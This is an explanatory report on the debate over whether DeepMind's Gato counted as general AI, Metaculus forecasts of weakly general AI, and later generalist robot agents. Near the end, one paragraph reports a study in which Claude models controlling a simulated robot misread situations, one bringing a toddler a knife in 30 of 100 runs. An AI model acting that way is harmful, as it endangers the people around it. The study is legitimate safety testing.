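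Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended Gato on that ground. When a reader of a LessWrong thread about the paper asked whether Gato could fairly be called AGI, he answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI." He would have been somewhat surprised to see significant positive transfer in such a small network trained on so few tasks. But he expected transfer to appear as networks grew and trained for longer on more tasks, and he thought a single network mattered because separate models stored on a drive could never benefit from it.

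The commenter with the cloud drive accepted that this might happen but thought it was the wrong test, because almost everything in machine learning improves with scale. An engineer with a fixed budget can spend it on a network that trains on everything, or on one that trains longer on whatever is relevant to the task at hand. Gato is at one extreme, a single-task model is at the other, and the commenter expected the best choice to lie in between. Asking whether Gato's approach is the best use of a budget is a more demanding test than asking whether Gato would improve with scale, and the results at 364 million parameters mostly support the commenter. They don't rule out that a much larger network would reverse the order, and researchers who built later robot models tested this.

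Others thought transfer was beside the point because no number of demonstrations would teach Gato to simulate its actions. The LessWrong participant who had doubted that it could do so described Gato as mimicry and contrasted it with Dreamer, an agent that learns from such simulations. The participant expected a larger Gato to keep improving steadily until methods with built-in planning overtook it, and argued that most of the intelligence gained along the way would be in the demonstrations rather than the algorithm. This objection is strongest for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, but it is weaker as a claim about Gato's design, which also allows training by trial and error.

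### "The Game is Over!"

The most famous verdict came from Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors. Replying on Twitter to an opinion piece in The Next Web that had argued Gato was no step towards human-level AI, he wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" People often quote this as a claim that bigger networks would be enough, but his list of remaining problems also included better memory, more kinds of data, more efficient use of computing power and faster output. He thought solving these problems would deliver AGI, and that philosophical arguments about whether networks can handle symbols would not.

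Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that scaling helps but thought the field still lacked some fundamental concepts, above all a way for machines to learn, as babies do, how the world works. Loukides treats this as the central disagreement of the debate. LeCun also held that nobody knew how many such concepts the field would need, so nobody could say how long human-level AI would take.

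De Freitas and LeCun disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Both thought that Gato was not enough as it stood and that researchers still had problems to solve, but they disagreed about whether those problems were engineering problems or gaps in understanding. It can be hard to tell which kind a problem is. Gato's short context kept it from learning new tasks from a prompt, a very basic limitation for a system meant to be general, yet lengthening the context looks like an engineering problem of the sort on de Freitas's list. Gato's difficulty with the game Boxing is harder to classify, because more memory would not obviously stop earlier training from interfering with learning a new game.

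Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, mocked de Freitas's position as "Scaling-Über-Alles". He argued that language models had grown enormously and still made fluent, confident mistakes, and he saw the same unreliability in Gato. Gato's captions and conversations support his view of Gato, but they are weak evidence of what a larger network trained on more text would do.

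O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* argued that AI experts have often solved a small part of a complex problem and assumed that the solution would extend to the rest. It considered Gato at best "a false summit on the right path". That history is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares AGI essentially solved. But it can't show that a particular advance falls short, because someone who always predicts that more work remains will be right until the advance that finally succeeds.

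Much of this disagreement was about which measure of generality should count. Gato increased the number and variety of tasks that one network could handle, which included text, images, games and control of a real robot. "A Generalist Agent" reports no known earlier transformer trained on hundreds of tasks of such different kinds. On that measure, Kokotajlo's label is defensible. Gato did not raise the level of performance, since specialist models of the same size or smaller did better at Atari and Meta-World. Training on similar tasks helped it learn new ones, while wider training helped a little in two of four cases and hurt in one. Anyone who defines AGI by the ability to learn, as Grossman did when he imagined a Go champion taking up chess, had little reason in May 2022 to think that Gato had brought AGI closer.

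## The public forecast of weakly general AI, before and after Gato

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, hosts a well-known forecast of when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. The site combines the predictions into one figure and scores users on their accuracy. The median date was 2042 in early 2022 and 2029 by June. Most of that drop came before DeepMind announced Gato, so *Is Gato the Generalist AI We’ve Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* (Hans, 2022) is only partly right to present it as a response to Gato. The forecast was also always about something narrower than AGI.

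### Four tests for one system

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives the criteria in full. A single software system has to do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots. The judges chat by text with people and programs and try to tell them apart.
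- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only everyday knowledge can pin down. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Change "big" to "small" and "it" is the suitcase.
- Match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The system must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
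- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Metaculus describes all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. This slightly overstates people's ability, since one criterion is a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three-quarters of the students who take the test don't reach.

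The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. This rule excludes a set of specialist programs with a switch that picks one for each task. General AI in this sense mostly means breadth, with a fixed pass mark for each task, and only *Montezuma's Revenge* tests how fast a system learns.

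A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so Metaculus could settle the question in 2027 with a date in 2026.

An early version of the question applied the same four criteria to "an artificial general intelligence", and people kept using that name after the question was renamed. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Leong (2022) reported a fall in the median forecast for "the first AGI", though he conceded in a footnote that the criteria might not match what people usually mean by the term. One reader replied that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and that a system could do them all without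 being able to automate all human work. In an earlier discussion, another commenter had wondered how many of the forecasters had read the detailed criteria.

Metaculus has a second, stricter question about the first "general AI system", without the "weakly". The play-money betting site Manifold has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Each task need only be one that "at least some humans" can do. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and is adversarial, meaning the judges actively try to expose the machine. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system also needs expertise in many fields and enough skill with a robot to assemble a car from instructions. Alexander adds in *Through a Glass Darkly* that it must pass programming interviews.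 The Decoder's headline was about the weak question, whose tasks include school maths and an Atari game, so readers who saw only the headline would have thought the forecast was about human-like AI.

### How the median moved

The median forecast for weakly general AI was unstable long before Gato. It began in the 2050s, and Alexander reports that it dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose again, and one of Leong's readers, who put it at 2047 in October 2021, wondered whether people were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4. But Alexander writes that forecasters took 20 years off for GPT-3 and later put 15 back "for approximately no reason".

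The median forecast fell sharply in April 2022. Leong recorded 2036 on 12 April. Six days later Scott Alexander, in his newsletter *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), recorded 2033 and called the move the sharpest correction in the question's history. The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) gives several readings from that week, which show the median moving from November to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April.

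Others noted the figures for both questions. A reply to Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, did so that April, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a later post about a forecasting tournament, gives them as of 31 October. Together with Metaculus's own pages, they give this record:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
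|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | Gaensbauer |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| *12 May 2022* | *DeepMind announces Gato* | | Reed and colleagues |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
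| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

One reader fitted a line to the AGI predictions Metaculus users had made since the start of 2022 and found that the predicted date was moving 16 years closer each year. The trend implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023.

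Instead, the median forecast date for weakly general AI stopped moving earlier after spring 2023 and began moving later. The date was less than three years away then and still two years away in June 2026, so three years of rapid progress had brought the event only about one year closer. Later in 2026, the median moved earlier by more than nine months. At that point forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and a quarter after 1 November 2029, and the question was still open.

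These swings are a reason not to read much into any single figure. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule that extrapolates from past frequencies by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. That is respectable, but those were questions like whether a company will release a product by April, and a good record on them is little evidence that the site can forecast a date twenty years away.

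### How much of the fall was due to Gato

Between about March and 19 June 2022, the median forecast for weakly general AI fell by 13.8 years, from October 2042 to January 2029. It had already fallen by 10.7 years by 21 April, three weeks before DeepMind announced Gato. Gato could therefore account for at most about three years, or 22%, of the fall. Other events between 21 April and 19 June may also have contributed to those three years, including Flamingo, another DeepMind model, which combined images with text.

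Hans instead reports a drop from June 2033 to January 2027, which would be about 40% of a slightly larger overall fall. These dates are hard to reconcile with the blog's readings, since the blogger saw March 2029 on 22 June and Hans was writing on 24 June. Perhaps the median dipped and recovered, or Hans was looking at another of the site's figures. On either account, Gato can't have caused most of the overall fall.

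*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* links the April change in the forecast to three releases: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a description; PaLM, Google's large language model; and Chinchilla, which showed that laboratories had been training their models inefficiently. Alexander found it odd that these had halved the remaining time, from 20 years to 10, when he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. Forecasters who defended the change mostly pointed to PaLM. One wrote that Google could now turn money into better language models almost automatically. Another admitted that the results were predictable but thought they still removed some uncertainty about whether scaling would keep working. The second argument is sound in principle, but ten years is a large change to make in a month in response to results that most people expected.

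New forecasters could also have moved the median earlier, even if nobody changed their mind. A reader of Leong's post counted 284 forecasters on the question a month earlier and 354 on the day. Suppose that everyone names a single date, that the original 284 keep theirs, and that all 70 newcomers name very early ones. The median of the enlarged group is then roughly the 177th date in order. Since 70 of the dates before it belong to newcomers, it is the 107th date of the original group, which was that group's 38th percentile. The newcomers may have been better informed, but they may also have been frightened by a despairing post that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published on LessWrong, a forum that many Metaculus forecasters read. Alexander suspected an information cascade, in which people copy one another's alarm, but said he didn't know whether that could move a forecast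 this much.

The best testimony about Gato's own effect comes from a forecaster who publicly explained revising their forecast. They had worried that the question's wording could keep it open long after the capabilities existed. Language and video games might each improve quickly, but perhaps no laboratory would find it interesting to put "wordy things" and game playing into a single system. Gato removed that worry by combining both. The forecaster had predicted 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, and moved to 2026 after the news of Gato.

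The reasoning is easier to judge if one splits the date into two parts:

$$T = C + D$$

Here $T$ is the date on which the question resolves, $C$ is the date on which some laboratory could meet the criteria if it tried, and $D$ is the delay until one tries and shows the result. The forecaster's stated reason concerns $D$. Gato suggested that laboratories wanted to build combined systems, so the delay should be short. That is a good reason to change a forecast on this question, but little reason to change a forecast of when AI will be able to do most human work, because that date doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to build a single system that can both chat and play Atari games.

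Gato was also a doubtful reason to drop the worry. A member of DeepMind's safety team found it unsurprising and expected separate networks that use one another as tools to be far more economically useful. If so, a lab might build one system like Gato for research and then lose interest.

Between 20 April and 31 October 2022, the median for the weak question moved about four years earlier and the median for the strict one about five. If most forecasters had reasoned like this one, the weak question should have moved much more than the strict one. Alexander noticed the same pattern over a longer period and took it to mean that forecasters were responding to AI progress in general rather than to the particular tasks. The comparison isn't clean, since the strict question also requires one system and Gato controlled a real robot, which may have reassured people about that question too. Still,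 it is some evidence that the wording mattered little to most forecasters. This forecaster also mentioned deferring "somewhat to the community", so part of the move to 2026 may have been a response to other people's moves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had called Gato a sub-human-level AGI, said it was about what he would have expected. He compared the alarm to the early days of COVID-19, when many people took the virus seriously only once the hospitals filled up. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he explained that people often change their forecasts because they have thought harder about the arguments, and that they tend to do so around "splashy events" that get everyone talking about timelines. He had left his own forecast on this question alone for about two years, for example, and revisited it in April and May 2022, after starting a job at OpenAI and trying seriously to model the problem,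 so on a chart his change would look like a reaction to PaLM or Gato.

A related question suggests that the later part of the forecast's fall did surprise people. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022* (2020), users predicted what date the site's top forecasters would give, on that day, for the first "Artificial General Intelligence". When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the median prediction was May 2035, with only a quarter of the probability before May 2031. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. Some of the 81 participants had probably not updated their predictions since before the April fall, so the miss exaggerates the surprise. Gato was also only one of the things that happened between April and July.

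### Four conditions at once

A question with several criteria resolves later than most people's sense of how good AI is would suggest. Suppose that by some date each of the four has a 90% chance of being met, and that the chances are independent. The chance that a system has met all of them is

$$0.9^4 = 0.656$$

or about 66%. To reach even odds overall, each needs a chance of $0.5^{1/4}$, which is 84%. So at the median date for the whole set, a forecaster should already be fairly confident about each item on it.

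The effect on the date can be large. Imagine that in every year each unmet criterion has a 20% chance of falling. Any one of them then has a median of 3.1 years. For all four the median is the time $t$ at which

$$\left(1 - 0.8^{t}\right)^4 = 0.5$$

which works out at 8.2 years. Nothing about the technology differs between the two figures.

Assuming the criteria are independent is too pessimistic, because a better model tends to be better at everything. The criteria also overlap. Judges in past Loebner contests asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, as Metaculus's administrators pointed out, so a system that passes the Turing test has probably done well on the schemas too. If a system always met either all four criteria or none, the joint chance would be 90%, so the true figure is presumably between 66% and 90%.

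But better models do not help with the last step, in which someone has to run the tests or vouch for the result. If $q$ is the chance that anyone does so by the date in question, the overall probability cannot be higher than $q$. For example, if models were certain to be able to pass everything by 2027 but there were only a 50% chance that anyone would demonstrate it, the forecast for 2027 would be 50%, and making the models ten times better would not change it.

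### Why the question stayed open

By early 2026 people were arguing that nearly all the criteria had been met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) covered the discussion that followed about which criteria models had really met.

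Mollick's list names three different models, whereas Metaculus requires a single one. This is probably a technicality, since a newer model can generally do what its predecessors did, but the rules require a demonstration or a statement about a particular system. The Winograd claim also depends on which test was used, because the rules require a robust version such as Winogrande. A good score on the original, smaller set of schemas wouldn't be enough.

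The SAT criterion was flawed because it limited how many SAT exams a model's training data could include. A model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten, which would break the limit, and laboratories seldom disclose their training data. A frontier model could get every answer right and still fail, or at least be impossible to certify. A later copy of the criteria has no such limit, so Metaculus seems to have dropped it. Strong models can pass the test without it.

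The Turing test is harder to forecast. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. The other three have fixed pass marks, while a judge can keep looking for weaknesses, including some that have nothing to do with intelligence. One forum commenter observed that a judge could ask for something the developer's terms of service forbid. A person might play along, but a commercial chatbot will refuse and so reveal that it is a machine. A laboratory could train a version that doesn't refuse and that pretends to be human, but it would be a worse product, and the contest it would be built to win no longer exists.

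That leaves the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It is notorious among researchers because the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a system that learns from rewards has almost nothing to learn from. The 100-hour limit makes it harder. Each of the Atari specialists that supplied Gato's training data practised for 200 million steps, which takes more than 900 hours even at 60 steps a second. Gato's method avoids this practice only by copying an agent that has already done it.

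A system with broad knowledge might learn *Montezuma's Revenge* much faster. In a discussion of Gato, one commenter imagined an agent that had absorbed so much text and video that it would recognise the key and the rope on the screen and know what they were for. Gato mostly failed to show this kind of transfer when tested on new tasks, so the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion is a better test of generality than it looks. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which opened when the Metaculus median was October 2025, one user bet 500 units of play money on "no" because of this criterion and the rule about a unified system. The Metaculus question was still unresolved at the end of 2025.

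The question could resolve without AI becoming any more capable, because there may be an easy way to technically meet its criteria. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests fine-tuning an existing language model such as GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The model would count as unified because the same weights would handle all of these tasks and it could talk about what it was doing. But it would have learned very little that was general, and the fine-tuning would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

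Nobody has much reason to do it, though. A laboratory gains more from a model that writes software than from one that explores 24 rooms of a 1984 game. In 2022 Alexander quoted one of the site's top 100 forecasters, who was less worried about whether an AI could pass within a decade than about whether any given AI "will do all these tests". The forecaster who moved to 2026 had started with the same concern but dropped it because of Gato, and the concern proved more accurate than the new forecast.

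## Robot and game-playing generalists since Gato

Some of the generalist agents that followed Gato beat specialists, mainly because they were first trained on text and images. Training on many control tasks together has helped much less, and in one experiment it made performance worse.

In 2023 DeepMind's RoboCat extended Gato's design to several kinds of robot arm. The same year Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from many robots and trained its RT-X models on them. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) uses 1.2 million of that collection's recorded attempts, made by 22 kinds of robot.

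Gato started from random weights, so it had to learn what a block looks like from the same data it used to learn to stack one. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) points out that training from scratch is expensive, so researchers began with a vision-language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of images and text and can answer questions about pictures in words. Further training on robot recordings turns it into a vision-language-action model, which answers with actions. Google's RT-2 was an early example, and DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics models and its game-playing agent SIMA 2 on its general model Gemini.

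### How the Generalist Embodied Agent works

In December 2024, Szot's team at Apple and Georgia Tech described one such system, the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), which controls robot arms, moves around simulated houses, plays video games and operates phone apps. It builds on LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that can take in a series of images.

The model can only output tokens, so it needs a code for actions. Where an action is a choice from a list, GEA simply writes it in words, such as "pick apple". For continuous movements, Gato had rounded each number separately, but GEA uses a small network that learns a code for the whole movement. The network turns an action into a vector $z$ and finds the closest entry in a list of 512 learned vectors. It then finds the closest match to whatever is left over in a second list of 512:

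$$k_1 = \arg\min_k \lVert z - c_k \rVert, \qquad k_2 = \arg\min_k \lVert (z - c_{k_1}) - d_k \rVert$$

Here $c_k$ and $d_k$ are the entries of the two lists, and the positions $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the action's two tokens. For example, if the entries were plain numbers and the first list held only tenths, the closest entry to 0.37 would be 0.4, and the second list would supply the correction of −0.03. To move the robot, the software adds the two vectors and a decoder turns the sum back into motor commands. GEA needs two tokens per action for any of its robots, whereas Gato needed five for each movement of its block-stacking arm.

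The next stage is supervised imitation learning, much like Gato's. The model receives a description of the robot, an instruction, and the current image with up to three earlier ones, and learns to predict the recorded action. The recordings cover 2.2 million successful attempts by people, scripted programs and specialist agents. This stage took about two days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

A model that has seen only successes rarely sees anyone recover from a mistake. Once it makes a small error, it is in a situation that the recordings don't cover, and its errors can pile up. GEA therefore has a third stage, in which it practises by reinforcement learning in three simulators: picking up objects in a house (Habitat Pick), planning household chores (LangR) and playing the 16 Procgen video games. Szot and colleagues kept some imitation going at the same time, so that the model wouldn't forget its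 other skills:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEA}} = \sum_{i \in \text{simulators}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(i) \; + \; 0.1 \sum_{i \in \text{all domains}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(i)$$

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the agent expected. Training with PPO raised GEA's success rate from 60.5% to 82.5% on Habitat Pick and from 15.5% to 50% on LangR. Its Procgen score rose from 36.1% to 44% of an expert's. The average over the other tasks barely changed, but they included Atari, where GEA had no PPO training and its score fell from 40.3% to 32.7% of the human level.

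### GEA against specialists

On three of nine benchmarks, the final model beat the best specialist that Szot and colleagues list. It came within about two points on three more and clearly lost on the other three.

| Benchmark | GEA | Best specialist | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 94.7 | 84 | Object positions |
| CALVIN (robot arm) | 90.0 | 92.2* | Instructions, background |
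| ManiSkill (robot arm) | 13.6 | 47.8* | Object positions |
| Habitat Pick | 82.5 | 81.0* | House |
| Habitat Place | 93.5 | 95.5* | House |
| Habitat navigation | 62.5 | 72 | House |
| LangR (planning) | 50.0 | 51 | Instructions, house |
| Procgen (video games) | 44.0 | 25 | Background |
| Atari | 32.7 | 85 | Nothing |

The figures are success rates, except that Procgen and Atari scores are percentages of an expert's or a person's score. An asterisk marks a specialist that had information GEA lacked, such as depth readings or the simulator's record of where objects are. GEA fell just short of such specialists on CALVIN and Habitat Place despite having less information.

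Two of the three wins are less impressive than they look. On Procgen, GEA beat a specialist that uses one network for all 16 games, but it reaches less than half of the 100% mark set by agents that each trained on a single game. On Meta-World, GEA succeeded in 94.7% of attempts using only camera images, compared with 87% for Gato. DeepMind's small specialist of 2022 reached 96.6%, though on five more tasks and under different test conditions.

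The last column also shows that "unseen" usually means only modestly different in this research. GEA was tested with new houses, new wording and new positions, but on kinds of tasks it had trained on. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that it can't control an arbitrary robot in an arbitrary environment without further training. They found that after the supervised stage the model learned Habitat Pick by practice much faster than the raw vision-language model did. But the supervised stage had included 50,000 demonstrations of Habitat Pick, so this doesn't show that GEA learns *new* tasks faster.

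### Pretraining or practice on many tasks?

Szot and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter version of GEA to run a comparison much like Gato's held-back tests. They trained one copy on all the domains and others on a single domain each. They also trained a copy on all the domains from random weights, as Gato's designers had done.

| Test | Random start, all domains | Pretrained, own domain | Pretrained, all domains |
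|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick | 9.0 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| CALVIN | 0.0 | 35.5 | 48.0 |
| Procgen | 7.4 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 14.1 | 48.9 | 50.5 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 44.4 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| Average | 15.0 | 48.9 | 52.9 |

On average, pretraining added 38 points and training on the other domains added four. A randomly initialized model might have caught up somewhat with longer training, but hardly by 38 points. The four-point gain is less certain. When the team repeated the all-domain training with three random seeds, success on Habitat Pick ranged from 46.5% to 53%, so a gap of 2.5 points there means little. Only the gain on CALVIN is clearly larger than this chance variation. CALVIN involves moving objects with a robot arm, and much of the other training data also comes from robot arms.

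Most of the benefit of pretraining came from pretraining the part of the network that processes images. The average was 34% when only that part was pretrained and 19% when only the language part was. Reed and colleagues had guessed something similar about Gato's foraging result in DeepMind Lab.

The network in this comparison was only slightly larger than the 364-million-parameter one in Gato's held-back tests, so size can't explain much of the difference. Larger versions of GEA did score higher overall, but the comparison between training on one domain and training on all of them again used a single size. It therefore doesn't show whether larger networks benefit more from breadth.

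### When joint training hurts

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniActor*, trained one vision-language model to operate phone screens and control a robot arm. Trained on robot data alone, the model succeeded on 63.4% of attempts at LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks. Adding screen data lowered that to 50.5%. Mixing the data also lowered accuracy on the harder version of AndroidControl, which tests screen tasks, from 73.8% to 64.7%.

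To find the cause, they compared how each kind of data changed the weights. If $d_{\text{screen}}$ and $d_{\text{robot}}$ are the changes that the two kinds of training make to the same part of the network, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{d_{\text{screen}} \cdot d_{\text{robot}}}{\lVert d_{\text{screen}} \rVert \, \lVert d_{\text{robot}} \rVert}$$

is near 1 when both push the weights the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was much higher in the early layers, which handle the image and the instruction, than in the later ones, which produce the action. So they shared the first eight layers and gave each kind of task its own copy of the rest. Robot success rose to 69.5%, better than with robot data alone, and the harder AndroidControl score rose to 77.5%.

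This fits GEA's results well, because both suggest that seeing and reading transfer across tasks far more easily than acting does. It is weaker support for a single generalist, because the software specifies whether the task involves a screen or a robot, and OmniActor then runs layers specific to that task. It therefore still needs part of the switch that a collection of specialists needs. The six-point gain also calls for some caution, because a version with nearly all its weights separate scored 59.5%, four points below the robot specialist it should have matched.

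Hoepner and colleagues found a similar division of labour useful in the BabyAI grid world. They gave simulated agents different sets of moves; for example, only some could step diagonally. A shared network learned to predict the next few scenes on the way to a goal, and a separate small network for each agent converted those predictions into moves the agent could make. Pooling data from six agents improved task completion by up to 42.2% over training on one agent's data. This shows strong transfer between bodies, but the tests covered only one world and one family of tasks.

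### Robot models in unfamiliar scenes

The company Physical Intelligence makes π0.5, a vision-language-action model that many researchers use as a baseline. One test of such models has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. A single model learns all 50 from demonstrations in tidy scenes, then attempts them in both tidy scenes and randomly altered ones it has never seen (*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, 2026).

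In results collected in *CogACT2* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 73.1% of attempts in tidy scenes and 47.9% in altered ones. Other models did far worse in altered scenes. Fast-WAM, for example, fell from 77.8% to 1.9%. The best model tested in this way, Qwen-RobotManip, fell from 84.7% to 69.4%. When the training data also included altered scenes, π0.5 rose to 76.8% on them and Fast-WAM to 91.8%. So these models can handle variety, but several need to have seen it in training, which is a weak form of generality. None of these figures compares π0.5 with a network trained on just one of the tasks, so they don't show whether training on many tasks helped it.

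Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could apply motions learned on one robot to another without being specialised for each body. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a later version in November 2026. The Chinese technology journalist 易 (2026) reports in *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* that success at picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%, and at untying a bow from 0% to 70%. The baseline was an earlier model, so these gains show progress over time but not how the new model compares with specialists.

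The same model ran humanoid robots that sorted car parts on Mercedes production lines in Germany and Hungary, with 96% success. The robot's maker said a few weeks of extra training had clearly improved performance, which held up well in the factory. As 易 notes, Google didn't disclose the number of trials or how often people had to step in. A factory needs both figures before it can rely on the robot.

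### Language models that control robots

The most surprising results of 2026 came from models that nobody had presented as robot models. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, open-ended instructions, and performance in unfamiliar scenes with up to 25 distracting objects on the table. In September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on the simulated tasks. Astra used the camera images to choose where each gripper should go, and simple geometric software worked out the joint movements.

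Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts without any fine-tuning for the test, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. Its lead depends on the open-ended instructions, where it scored 31% to DM0.5's 2%. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. DM0.5 also did better on precision, with 17% to Astra's 4%. Unlike the robot models, Astra received short written descriptions of the tasks but had no training on the benchmark's demonstrations. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts under the same conditions as Astra, so not every language model has this ability.

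Astra can also learn from demonstrations without changing its weights, which Gato couldn't do because its context was too short. One example didn't help in tests by Zhang and colleagues. But in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra studied a task's training demonstrations beforehand and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and code. This raised its success rate on four humanoid robot tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. With such packages and ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, about three times its rate within the normal step limit.

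This is quick learning in the sense that nobody has to train a network. It's unclear whether it requires less data, because Astra had access to the same demonstrations that specialists learn from. The benefit also faded on tasks unlike the demonstrated ones. On real robots, demonstrations are expensive, and taking ten times as many steps can't undo a mistake like dropping a glass.

易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 64.9% on the simulated RoboDojo tasks by November, and gives 29.8% for Astra. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject, but its analysis is directly relevant to transfer. Among 21 language models, those better at writing code were usually better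 at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81). *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) similarly found that RoboDojo scores rise with general visual understanding and reasoning about physical scenes.

The newest leaders don't fit that explanation so neatly. In Playground's index, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to odds of

$$10^{\Delta/400}$$

of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by nine. Playground suspects that the laboratories have begun to fine-tune these models for robots. If so, part of the recent jump is specialist training inside a general model, and counting it all as transfer would exaggerate how far general ability carries over.

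Good judgement in text does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios but often misread the same situations when they controlled a simulated robot. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The tests deliberately looked for failures, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show a gap between how the models behave in text and in action.

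Many engineers now combine the two kinds of model. In one experiment in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movements and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Astra alone, however, sorted objects better than the combination did. The Mercedes robots also used one model to interpret the job and another to move the arms. In 2022, a member of DeepMind's safety team expected separate networks that would use one another as tools, and these systems look more like that than like a bigger Gato.

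### The 2022 predictions about a larger Gato

After Gato's release, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis said the company was scaling it up, and participants in the LessWrong discussion *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* made forecasts. DeepMind never released a model called Gato 2, so this section must consider Gato's successors instead.

One participant gave a 70% chance that the larger model would do better on most tasks than a version trained on one task alone, with the same amount of practice on that task. GEA led in all five domains, which fits the forecast, but most of the leads were tiny, and OmniActor's first attempt had the opposite result. The same participant gave a 75% chance of no significant new algorithms. That was wrong for GEA, which gained far more from pretraining and reinforcement learning than from extra domains.

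The participant was also 90% confident that the larger model would do worse than people on Atari games it had not trained on. GEA averaged about a third of the human score even on games it had trained on, so the forecast seems likely to hold for that generation of models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, is a more direct test for newer models.

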